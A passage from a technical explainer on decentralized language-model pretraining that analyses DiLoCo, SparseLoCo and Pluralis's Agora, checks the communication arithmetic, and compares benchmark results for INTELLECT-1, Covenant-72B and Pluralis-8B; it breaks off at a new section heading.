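2. Each peer trains alone on its own share of the text for a fixed number of local steps. INTELLECT-1 used 100.
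3. Each peer subtracts its final weights from its starting weights, which gives its pseudo-gradient.
4. The peers average their pseudo-gradients, multiply the average by a step size α, and subtract the result from the starting weights. This is the outer update, and everyone begins the next round from it.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and after a round it is 0.90 on one peer and 0.94 on another. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If α is 1, the new shared value is 0.92, halfway between the two peers' values. If α is 0.65, it is 0.948. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, so movement in a consistent direction builds up over several rounds.

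In ordinary training, all the machines share the same weights at every step. Each DiLoCo peer instead updates its own copy for many steps before averaging, so the copies can drift apart. Averaging makes them identical again, but the result differs from what joint training would have produced. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments still found only a small loss of quality when peers took up to 500 local steps between averages, and so communicated up to 500 times less often.

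Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google later reported even more favourable results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They noted that DiLoCo had matched or beaten ordinary data-parallel training on models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, but that nobody knew whether this would hold for larger ones. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's loss from the results of smaller ones. To their surprise, the formulas predicted that in many settings DiLoCo would reach a lower loss than ordinary training on the same number of text tokens. When they trained larger models to check, DiLoCo did reach a lower loss, with over 100 times less communication.

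These controlled comparisons show that infrequent exchange doesn't have to harm a model, but the results depend on good settings. Charles and colleagues point out that DiLoCo has settings that ordinary training lacks, and that tuning them may cost too much at large scale. Covenant AI had to change one of them, α, while training Covenant-72B. The loss began to level off at around 110,000 local steps, and Lidin and colleagues report that cutting α from 1 to 0.65 helped.

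### SparseLoCo: sending one change in 64

DiLoCo makes exchanges rarer, but each exchange still covers every weight. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion weights, so at 32 bits each a full pseudo-gradient would take up 291 gigabytes. SparseLoCo sends only the largest changes and keeps a record of what it left out. At the end of each round, every peer calculates:

Δ = starting weights − final weights

a = β × e + Δ

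sent = Q(Top-k(a))

new e = a − sent

Here Δ is the pseudo-gradient, and e, which starts at zero, is the record of earlier changes that the peer didn't send. Top-k keeps the k values with the largest magnitude and sets the others to zero. Q rounds the values that Top-k keeps. The last line, called error feedback, stores whatever the selection and rounding removed so that the peer can try to send it later. The factor β, which is 0.95 for Covenant-72B, makes the record fade slowly.

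For example, suppose a weight changes by 0.2 every round, in a block where only values above 0.5 are large enough to send. After the first round, the peer stores 0.2. After the second, it has 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.39, which is still too small. After the third, it has 0.95 × 0.39 + 0.2 = 0.57, so it sends the change and the record for that weight drops to nearly zero. The weight should have moved by 0.6 over the three rounds, and the other peers have received 0.57 of that.

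Lidin and colleagues write that error feedback allows heavy compression "without information loss", which is a little too strong when β is below 1. With β at 0.95, a steady change can build up to at most 20 times its own size, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20. If a weight's change always stays below a twentieth of the cut-off, it would never be sent. Such changes are tiny, and only experiments can show whether losing them matters.

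The rounding is crude. The method's developers, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, describe it in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). They take the values selected from one of the model's weight matrices and calculate their mean and standard deviation. They then divide the range within six standard deviations of the mean into four equal bins and replace each value with the average of its bin. Two bits are enough to identify a value's bin. The two middle bins cover everything within three standard deviations of the mean, which in any set of numbers is at least eight-ninths of the values. For most values, the receiver therefore learns little more than whether the weight should go up or down.

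Covenant-72B achieves its 146-fold compression by keeping 64 values in each block and using 14 bits for each, or 896 bits per block. Twelve of the 14 bits record the value's position in the block. In theory, about 7.4 bits would be enough for the position, which would raise the compression to nearly 220-fold, but Lidin and colleagues found that such an encoding added too much overhead to be worthwhile.

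Sarfi and colleagues tested SparseLoCo by training models with 178 million, 512 million and 2 billion parameters on the same collection of web text. They compared it with DiLoCo, Nous Research's compression method DeMo, and ordinary data-parallel training. Most of the tests used the 512-million-parameter model, eight workers and 15 local steps. They switched error feedback off for the first 5% of rounds, which made training more stable. Lidin and colleagues report that SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo in this work, even though it sends far less data.

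The largest of these models is about one thirty-sixth the size of Covenant-72B, which was also trained with more peers and twice as many local steps per round. Lidin and colleagues did not train a second 72-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way for comparison, which would have doubled the experiment's cost. The controlled evidence for SparseLoCo therefore covers only small models, and its quality at 72 billion parameters has to be judged against other teams' models.

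### How much of the time the chips compute

Lidin and colleagues measured speed by the share of each round that peers spend on computing. In the Covenant-72B run a round had 20 minutes of computing followed by 70 seconds of communication on average:

20 ÷ (20 + 70/60) ≈ 94.5%

INTELLECT-1 reportedly spent 38 minutes computing for every 8.3 minutes communicating, so it was computing 82.1% of the time. Epoch AI puts the communication at 7 minutes, which would raise that share to 84%. Covenant AI's method achieved a higher share with a model seven times as large, even though it exchanged data every 30 steps instead of every 100. In an earlier test on a model with 8 billion parameters, SparseLoCo took 4.5 minutes for computing and 12 seconds for communication, a share of 95.7%.

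These percentages don't measure how much of the chips' capacity was used during computing. In one round, a Covenant-72B peer processed 30 batches of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. By the rule of six, that takes about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Spread over 20 minutes and eight B200 chips, this is 5.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, about a quarter of Nvidia's rating of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Data-centre runs also fall well short of their chips' ratings, so decentralization doesn't account for the whole shortfall. But the organisers fixed the computing period at 20 minutes for every peer, so if a peer finished its 30 batches early, the time it then spent waiting would still count as computing.

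### The 70 seconds don't fit the stated connection

Lidin and colleagues give the 70 seconds for connections on which "each node does not exceed 500 Mb/s downlink and 110 Mb/s uplink". These limits are hard to square with the amount of data. A compressed update for the whole model consists of 17.8 million blocks of 896 bits, which makes 15.9 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes. Each peer uploads one update to online storage and then downloads those that the validator has selected, up to 20 of them:

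upload: 15.9 gigabits ÷ 110 megabits per second ≈ 145 seconds

download: 20 × 15.9 gigabits ÷ 500 megabits per second ≈ 640 seconds

Together, the upload and download would take about 13 minutes. The upload alone would take twice the reported time. To download 20 updates in 70 seconds, a peer would need about 4.5 gigabits per second, nine times the stated limit. On average only about 17 peers contributed to each round, which reduces the discrepancy slightly.

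One possible explanation is that the bandwidth limits applied to each chip rather than each server. A peer with eight chips would then have 880 megabits per second for uploading and 4 gigabits per second for downloading. The upload would take 18 seconds and the download 80, or 67 with 17 contributors, which is close to the reported figure if the upload and download overlap. This would also fit the earlier run with 8 billion parameters and 15 peers, where the whole exchange reportedly took 12 seconds. At 110 megabits per second, the upload alone would have taken 16 seconds. With eight times the bandwidth, the whole exchange would have taken about 9.

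But the paper's wording doesn't support this reading. The limits are for each node, and the paper counts INTELLECT-1's 112 chips as 14 nodes, so a node there is a server with eight chips. The discrepancy remains unexplained. If the peers had been restricted to the stated speeds, they would have spent about 61% of their time computing instead of 94.5%. Training would still have been possible, but the run would have taken roughly one and a half times as long. The 94.5% is better read as a result for servers with connections of several gigabits per second, which are common in data centres but rare in homes.

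The calculation also shows that SparseLoCo saves less as more peers contribute. In ordinary training, machines can add up their updates as they pass them along, so each one sends and receives roughly twice the size of the model, however many machines take part. For Covenant-72B that would be about 580 gigabytes. SparseLoCo compresses each update 146-fold, to about 2 gigabytes, but peers download every contributor's update separately. With 20 contributors, each peer downloads 40 gigabytes, which is only about a fifteenth of what ordinary training would need. At nearly 300 contributors, a single exchange would take as much data as in ordinary training, though peers would still save by exchanging only once every 30 steps. Covenant AI avoided this problem by limiting each round to 20 contributors.

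### Agora: dividing the layers among machines

No machine in Pluralis's system holds a whole model, so none has to send updates for one. For Pluralis-8B, the company divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages, with six layers each in the first and last stages and four in each of the others. Several machines hold copies of each stage. As Avraham and colleagues describe it, a coordinating program sends text to a machine in the first stage and gets back activations, the intermediate results that the next layers need. It passes these to a machine in the second stage, and so on until the last stage calculates the loss. The program then goes back through the same machines in reverse order, and each works out how its own weights should change.

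Each coordinating program gives faster machines more work and skips any that have failed. It handles only one piece of text at a time, so one program alone would leave most of the stages idle, and about 745 ran at once. To save memory, the machines recalculate their intermediate results on the backward trip instead of storing them. This adds about a third to the arithmetic, because the extra forward pass takes two operations per parameter on top of the usual six.

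Without compression, the activations would overwhelm a home connection. A sequence of 4,096 text tokens produces 5,120 numbers for each token at the boundary between two stages:

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits

At 200 megabits per second, sending this takes 3.4 seconds, while the machines in the middle stages typically needed less than 0.3 seconds to compute their part. Pluralis reduces the traffic 100 times by restricting the model itself. Everything that the layers add to the activations has to lie along the same 51 or so directions, out of 5,120 possible ones. The sender transmits only the 51 amounts for each text token, and the receiver, which knows the directions, rebuilds the full activations exactly. The designers enforce this by building each layer's output matrix W from a small matrix Z, which they train, and a matrix U of shared directions:

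W = Z × Uᵀ

So the transmission loses no information, but the restrictions on the model leave it with 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for an ordinary model of the same shape. Any loss in quality would come from those restrictions.

Machines that hold the same stage also have to keep their weights similar. Each one takes its own training steps, so the copies drift apart, as they do in DiLoCo. Every 20 steps they average a different 5% of their weights, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. Training continues during the exchange, so a machine's weights have already changed by the time the average arrives, and overwriting them would erase the recent progress. The machine therefore adds to each weight only the difference between the average and its value when the exchange began. If a weight was 1.00 when the exchange began and has since moved to 1.01,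 and the average is 1.04, the new value is 1.01 + (1.04 − 1.00) = 1.05.

An outside contributor's machine had to exchange about 1.45 gigabits in each of these rounds, which took place about every 17 minutes. Activations use more bandwidth because they are sent constantly. Before the run, Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor might need to send and receive about 186 megabits per second in the worst case, roughly three times the 60 megabits that Epoch AI assumes for a typical home upload. Exchanging the weights at 16 bits each instead of 32 would lower the estimate to 113. They required contributors to have a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. Agora works with home graphics cards, but it needs a faster connection than many homes have.

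### Speed and loss in the Pluralis run

Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 text tokens per second. Avraham and colleagues divided this by the rated computing power of all the participating chips and got 4.2 text tokens per trillion operations. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips, processes about 6.7, so Agora reached 63% of the cluster's efficiency. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion operations per second, so the whole network worked about as fast as 26 H100s, or a little over three standard servers.

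Network delays explain only part of the gap. The last stage had the most work and limited the speed of the others. Chips in the five middle stages were busy less than half the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare capacity there so that departures wouldn't slow the run. In these stages the median wait for data was 139 milliseconds, compared with 276 milliseconds of computing. But for fast chips on slow connections, the wait was 1.5 to nearly 2 times as long as the computing.

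The 63% also depends on machines that Pluralis ran itself. It ran the first and last stages entirely on its own cloud servers, which supplied about 30% of the network's rated computing power, and kept four of its own machines in each middle stage. Only these company machines averaged the weights, because an outsider who left partway through would have spoiled the round for everyone. A network of only volunteers might well be slower.

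The table compares the three runs. Its last column mixes two measures that aren't directly comparable, because a chip can be computing nearly all the time and still work inefficiently.

| Run | What each peer sends | How often | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | The change to every weight, at 8 bits each | Every 100 steps | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | The largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, at 14 bits each | Every 30 steps | Computing 94.5% of the time |
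| Pluralis-8B | Activations, compressed 100 times, and 5% of its weights | Activations constantly, weights every 20 steps | 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster |

Pluralis-8B ended with a training loss of 2.41, meaning that on average it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely text tokens. This figure is hard to interpret alone because the loss depends on the text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. The run also stopped after 60,000 of its 154,900 scheduled steps. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training, which lowers the loss, but Pluralis-8B's adjustments had not shrunk much when the run stopped.

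Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on identical machines in a dedicated cluster with reliable connections. Its loss was slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's at the same point, and they conclude that their run came "within a small margin" of centralized training. But the reference model had the same restriction on its activations and the same sparse averaging of weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of unreliable and unequal machines. Any harm from the compression would affect both models and wouldn't show in the difference between them. Avraham and colleagues are open about using the same compression in both models, which makes sense for testing whether the network can cope with strangers' computers. Measuring the effect of compression would require training an ordinary model on the same text.

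The reference run also stopped after 27,000 steps, less than halfway through, so it provides no comparison for the final loss of 2.41. It therefore doesn't cover the period around step 40,000, when many contributors left at once and the loss rose briefly. The loss recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention, but at about 50 seconds per step, that took a day or more.

In smaller experiments, on models with 1 billion parameters, training coped with differences between machines of up to ten to one. It got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered fully after the organisers removed the ones that kept failing. The team used this result to set a rule for the large run, in which a machine that missed two out of three averaging rounds had to leave. Avraham and colleagues also report that building the restriction into the weight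 matrices, which leaves fewer parameters to train, didn't harm convergence. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the restriction lowers the quality of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on hundreds of billions of text tokens.

### Larger models and more peers

Making the model larger should ease the communication problem in Agora because computing grows faster than communication, as Long had argued. Connection delays also take up a smaller share of the time when each machine has more to do. Compression may improve too, since Pluralis's 1-billion-parameter model needed 40 directions for a width of 2,048, while Pluralis-8B needed only about 51 for a width of 5,120. Avraham and colleagues do not claim a law from two models. They also note that if a larger model needs more stages, each piece of text has to make more trips across the internet.

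Epoch AI estimated how much larger models could get using known techniques when every peer holds a copy of the whole model. INTELLECT-1 sent all its changes at 8 bits. Using 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the changes would cut traffic eightfold, which would permit a model eight times as large. Larger models also need proportionally more text, so training compute could grow about 64 times. Covenant-72B has since come close to that increase in size, with seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, but it used only slightly more text. Another technique, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges different parts of the model at different times while the chips continue to compute. Epoch AI thought this could double the model size again.

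Adding peers is harder on quality. From the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI calculated that going from one DiLoCo node to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so the eight need about 1.5 times as much to reach the same quality. This doesn't contradict the finding that DiLoCo can beat ordinary training, because Epoch AI compared DiLoCo on one node with DiLoCo on eight. If every eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for N nodes is:

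1.5^(log N ÷ log 8)

For 10,000 nodes this gives about 6, the figure Epoch AI reports. For the 20 peers of Covenant-72B it would give about 1.8. That may be too pessimistic, since SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo in its developers' tests, but checking this for Covenant-72B would require a matching model trained centrally.

Pluralis ran into a similar problem with a different method. The last stage was slowing the whole run, but the team decided not to give it more machines because more copies of that stage would drift further apart, and it expected the slower learning to outweigh the gain in speed. Its measurements suggest that the copies were already drifting considerably. Over the 500 steps between saved snapshots, the average of the copies typically moved slightly less than the copies differed from one another. Avraham and colleagues suggest that averaging the copies every 10 steps instead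 of every 20 might help, though this would double the traffic from averaging.

The builders' plans depend on much larger networks than these. Epoch AI estimates the penalty for 10,000 nodes from a result for eight, and calls the extrapolation naive for that reason. If the extrapolation holds, 10,000 equal peers would accomplish about as much as 1,700 peers that lost nothing by working apart. Epoch AI suggests making up for the penalty with longer training or more machines.

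## What the models trained from scratch scored

Three large decentralized pretraining runs have produced models. Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1 in late 2024, Covenant AI presented Covenant-72B in March 2026, and Pluralis ended its Pluralis-8B run in June 2026. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B have scores on standard tests, while the main published result for Pluralis-8B is its training loss.

### How the tests work

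Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B and five other models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA test school-level science. Each PIQA question gives two ways of doing an everyday task, only one of which would work. HellaSwag gives a short passage and four possible continuations, and WinoGrande gives a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. Guessing scores 50% on PIQA and WinoGrande and about 25% on the others.

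A model that has only been pretrained can only continue text, so it may not give a clear answer to a question. The test software therefore compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

Scores also depend on how many solved examples come before each question. A test with none is called zero-shot, and one with a few is called few-shot. INTELLECT-1, for example, scored 37.5% on MMLU with five examples in Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), but 32.7% with none when Lidin and colleagues tested it. Both figures can be right, but zero-shot and few-shot scores aren't directly comparable.

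All the scores in this table are zero-shot percentages from Lidin and colleagues, who did not test Pluralis-8B. The FLOP figures come from the rule of six, except the one for Pluralis-8B, which its developers measured.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Llama 2 7B | Pluralis-8B | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where trained | Internet | Data centre | Internet | Internet | Internet | Data centre | Data centre |
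| Parameters (billions) | 10 | 7 | 8.6 | 40 | 72.7 | 65 | 70 |
| Text tokens (trillions) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Training FLOP | 6.0 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 45.1 | – | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.8 | – | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 78.7 | – | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
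| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 44.2 | – | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 76.2 | – | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 69.4 | – | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 41.7 | – | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Consilience was still in training, according to Lidin and colleagues, and its tested checkpoint did no better than guessing on MMLU.

### INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 is now mainly of historical interest. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* calls its results "promising for a 10B model trained on a trillion tokens" and takes them as strong evidence that DiLoCo works at that size. It also says the model lagged behind the best models of the time, which were trained on about ten times as much text.

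Llama 2 7B is a reasonable comparison for INTELLECT-1, which took about 71% as much compute. INTELLECT-1 scored lower on all seven tests, by two points or less on four of them, but by about six on HellaSwag and WinoGrande and nine on MMLU. Its developers showed that a model of this size could learn when trained over the internet. The comparison can't establish whether it learned as well as it would have in a data centre, because the two models also differ in size and training data.

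The base model was weak at reasoning. Given five examples, it solved 8.1% of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. It scored 26.1% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, which is about what guessing would score. Post-training raised the GSM8K score to 38.6% and the five-example MMLU score to 49.9%.

### Covenant-72B's compute

Covenant-72B took about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but only 88% as much as K2 and 57% as much as Llama 2 70B.

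The 1.1 trillion text tokens reported for Covenant-72B is an estimate. Peers send in only their pseudo-gradients, as Templar explained during the run, and a peer's owner with better code or faster hardware may process more text than the organisers expect. The team estimated the total from the number of active peers, batch size, sequence length and number of local steps, then corrected it for failed uploads.

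The averages in the finished paper point to a slightly higher total. By the recommended settings, a peer processed about 11.8 million text tokens per round. An average of 16.9 peers contributed, and the run had 6,190 rounds:

11.8 million × 16.9 × 6,190 ≈ 1.23 trillion

At that figure, Covenant-72B would have taken about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly as much as K2. The correction for failed uploads may account for the difference. Either way, K2 used a similar amount of compute, and Llama 2 70B used clearly more.

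### Covenant-72B against K2 and Llama 2 70B

Covenant-72B scores about a point and a half higher than both models on MMLU. It scores lower than both on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. It also scores about one point lower than both on PIQA, which they don't mention in their discussion of the results.

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. When a model answers n questions and gets a fraction p of them right, the standard error of its score is roughly:

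√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so a score of 44% has a standard error of 2.2 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so Covenant-72B's deficits of 4.0 and 5.4 points could plausibly be due to chance. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the standard error of a difference is under 0.6 points, so a lead of 1.5 points is probably real, though small.

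If we count only gaps of at least twice their standard error, Covenant-72B scored higher than K2 on ARC-Easy and MMLU and lower on HellaSwag. It scored higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU and lower on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The other gaps are too small to show which model is better, but all the models answered the same questions, so comparing their results question by question could detect smaller differences.

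This is a respectable result for a model trained by strangers over the internet. It makes a very large loss of quality unlikely. If the method had wasted nine-tenths of the computing, Covenant-72B should have resembled a model trained with about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Llama 2 7B took more than that, yet Covenant-72B beats it by 25 points on MMLU and by more than 11 on ARC-Challenge. (On OpenBookQA the two are level.)

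A moderate loss is harder to rule out, because the models differ in more than their training method. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparisons are "not fully controlled". The most important other difference is probably the training text.

### The final phase of training

Most of Covenant-72B's training text comes from a collection made after Llama 2's release in July 2023. Training ended with a short phase on higher-quality material, including instructions, code, mathematics and synthetic web text. This phase also reused some ordinary web text from earlier in training so that the model would not lose what it had learned.

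In an appendix, Lidin and colleagues compare the model before and after this phase:

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | +4.6 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 | −0.8 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 | −0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 | +0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 | −0.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 | −0.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 | +0.2 |

The phase used the last 14.2 billion text tokens, about 1.3% of the total, and raised Covenant-72B's MMLU score by 4.6 points. Every other score changed by less than one point. Before this phase, the model was about three points behind K2 and Llama 2 70B on MMLU, so the lead emphasized in its publicity came entirely from those tokens.

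Finishing pretraining on selected text is legitimate and now common among developers, and peers on the network carried out this phase in the same way as the rest. But a gain from better text isn't evidence about decentralized training, and readers can't tell from the final score alone how much of it came from the text.

Part of the gain may also come from familiarity with the format. A model trained on instructions has seen many questions followed by answers, which should help it most when the test provides no examples. INTELLECT-1 scored 4.8 points higher on MMLU when the test provided five examples, about as much as Covenant-72B gained from its final phase. The comparison is only suggestive, because that phase also contained material that could have taught Covenant-72B more about the subjects tested.

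### A smaller model trained on the same text

Almost all of Covenant-72B's training text came from DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a project that compares ways of selecting training text from the web. In June 2024, the project released a model of its own with 7 billion parameters to show how much careful selection can achieve. Its developers trained it on 2.5 trillion text tokens, drawn from a mixture that was about 93% DCLM web text, with code and mathematics making up the rest. That took:

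6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2.5 × 10¹² ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP

DCLM-Baseline-7B used 22% of Covenant-72B's compute and is a tenth of the size. The DCLM Team's *Model Card for DCLM-Baseline-7B* (2024) gives two MMLU scores, 57.7% without examples and 63.7% with a few. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% without examples, so DCLM-Baseline-7B's comparable score is 57.7%. The gap is 9.4 points, or 4.8 using Covenant-72B's score before its final phase.

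On HellaSwag, where the card also gives a zero-shot score, the models scored nearly the same. The small one scored 79.9%, and Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, or 81.4% before the final phase. The two teams used different test software, so a difference of about a point may not be meaningful. For the remaining tests, the card doesn't state how many examples were in the prompt, so a close comparison would be unreliable.

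The larger run produced a better model, at least on MMLU. But the improvement before the final phase is modest for four and a half times the compute. There are several possible reasons, and the scores aren't enough to show which ones apply. Extra compute generally brings diminishing returns. Covenant-72B's developers used much of theirs to train a larger model, while the DCLM model trained on more than twice as much text, including mathematics and code from the start. Infrequent, compressed exchanges between peers may also have wasted some of Covenant-72B's compute.

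The scores do show how much good training data can obscure differences in training compute. The DCLM Team compared its model with others of similar size, giving each model examples in the prompt. The FLOP figures in the table below are again estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Model | Text tokens (trillions) | Training FLOP | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
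| Falcon 7B | 1 | 4.2 × 10²² | 27.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.8 |
| OLMo-1.7 7B | 2.1 | 8.8 × 10²² | 54.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline-7B | 2.5 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 63.7 |
| Gemma 8B | 6 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.2 |

The DCLM model scored 18 points higher than Llama 2 7B with only 25% more compute, probably mostly because of its training text and recipe. Covenant-72B had the same advantage in text over Llama 2 70B and scored 1.5 points higher. It also used 43% less compute, which would tend to lower its score. But a 72-billion-parameter model trained on the same text in a data centre might have scored well above 67.1%. If so, decentralized training lowered the score in a way that the comparison with Llama 2 70B doesn't show.

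Epoch AI's extrapolation implied that training with 20 peers would need 1.8 times as much compute to get the same result. These scores are consistent with a penalty of that size or with none. The small experiments on identical text, in which SparseLoCo did well, are still better evidence about the method than any comparison with Llama 2.

### Stronger baselines

Templar sensibly chose K2 as its main baseline because K2's published checkpoints let the team see during training whether its own run was on course. Llama 2 70B, which has a similar size and architecture, is also a useful comparison for checking whether a training run is healthy.

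They are less useful for judging how good a model Covenant AI had produced by 2026. By June 2024, almost two years earlier, several open models with about a tenth as many parameters had reached similar MMLU scores. With examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% and Gemma 8B scored 64.3%. Llama 3 8B used 1.5 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B, and Gemma 8B used about 60% as much as Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues tested their base model only without examples, so the nearest comparison is their chat model, which scored 67.4% with five examples.

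Other small models scored higher. The DCLM Team lists Qwen-2 7B at 71.9% and Phi-3 7B at 69.9%, but it doesn't know how much text their developers used, so their compute is uncertain. A model with 7 billion parameters would need to train on more than 11 trillion tokens to use as much compute as Covenant-72B.

At 16 bits per parameter, Covenant-72B's weights take up about 145 gigabytes, more than a single Nvidia H100 can hold. Llama 3 8B's weights take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a good home graphics card. The smaller model also needs about a ninth as much arithmetic to produce each token. A user choosing between them on these scores would have little reason to pick the larger one.

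These comparisons are a slightly unfair test of Covenant AI's method. Makers of small models train them on far more text than would minimize the training cost of reaching a given quality, because small models cost less to run. Covenant AI wanted to show that its network could train a large model, and it did. But the comparisons do help show how useful the model is, and they weaken enthusiasts' claim that the run let decentralized training catch up with the large laboratories.

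### The chat model

Covenant AI also produced a chat version by training the base model on 14.8 billion text tokens of conversations and worked answers. The examples were up to 4,096 tokens long in the first stage and up to 8,192 in the second, which is four times the length used in pretraining. The team left out examples in which a model reasons at length before answering. It did the chat training separately from the permissionless run. By the rule of six, this training added a little over 1% to the compute.

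The results were mixed. The table gives percentage scores for MMLU and for the benchmarks on which Lidin and colleagues found the most informative differences.

| Test | What it measures | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | Llama 2 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions, such as a word limit | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
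| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about long stories | 39.7 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 40.9 | 45.4 | 35.2 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 67.4 | 67.9 | 63.1 |

Covenant-72B-Chat did best of the three on IFEval and MATH, the two results Lidin and colleagues highlight. It beat Llama 2 70B Chat on eight of the 13 tests they reported, but beat K2-Chat on only four. It did worst on reasoning, trailing K2-Chat by about 15 points on both GSM8K and BBH and scoring slightly below even Llama 2 7B Chat (40.2%) on MuSR.

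It is odd for a model to be ahead in competition mathematics but far behind in school mathematics. The fine-tuning examples could explain this, since different collections prepare a model for different kinds of problem. Scoring may also contribute, because Lidin and colleagues used the strict version of GSM8K, which accepts an answer only in the expected format, but checked MATH answers with a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions.

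The large lead on IFEval also calls for some caution. Chat models are trained with special markers around each message. Lidin and colleagues tested the Llama 2 chat models without these markers because Llama 2's format didn't work with how the test software presents examples. That may have lowered their scores, particularly on a test of following instructions. K2-Chat was tested with its usual format, so Covenant-72B-Chat's 19-point lead over it is more informative.

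These results are weak evidence about decentralized pretraining, because Covenant AI did its fine-tuning separately and fine-tuning can change scores on such tests a great deal. It raised INTELLECT-1's GSM8K score from 8.1% to 38.6%, for example. The chat scores are most useful as a description of the model a user would get, which follows instructions well for its generation but is weak at multi-step reasoning.

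### Pluralis-8B

Avraham and colleagues wanted to show that their system could train about as well as a centralized one, not to build a state-of-the-art model. They chose the training loss against a reference run as the natural measure. Their specifications for the finished model include its final loss of 2.41 but no benchmark scores. They designed the run's public dashboard to show accuracy on standard tests during training, but on 19 May, five days after the start, it had no test results for Pluralis-8B yet.

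Without such scores, no one can rank Pluralis-8B against INTELLECT-1 or Llama 2 7B. Its training compute is a poor guide to its quality, since Falcon 7B used somewhat more and did little better than guessing on MMLU, even with examples in the prompt, while the DCLM model used a little over three times as much and scored 63.7%. Training on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, might help Pluralis-8B on knowledge tests, but its early stop and the restrictions on its weights might hurt its performance.

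The compute itself is well documented. Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. The rule of six gives 2.6 × 10²², probably because it ignores attention, the part of the calculation that relates each text token to the others in its sequence. For this model, attention adds roughly 8 billion operations per text token to the 52 billion from the rule:

500 billion × 60 billion ≈ 3.0 × 10²² FLOP

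Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports 531.8 billion text tokens for the run instead of 500 billion. Multiplying the published batch size by the number of steps gives 503 billion, which supports the lower figure.

The same page lists two smaller runs. Node0-7.5B, from September 2025, used 36.6 billion text tokens and about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. In September 2026 the company trained Pluralis-13B on 62.4 billion tokens to test new software for coordinating peers and passing data directly between them. If the 13B in its name is its parameter count, that run took about 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pluralis-13B is the company's largest model, but its training used about a sixth as much compute as Pluralis-8B's.

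## Announced runs, stopped runs and models built on others' weights

Pluralis-8B stopped after 39% of its scheduled training steps. Several other projects fell much further short of what they had announced. The largest shortfall was on Bittensor's Subnet 3, where Covenant AI had trained Covenant-72B.

### The trillion-parameter promise

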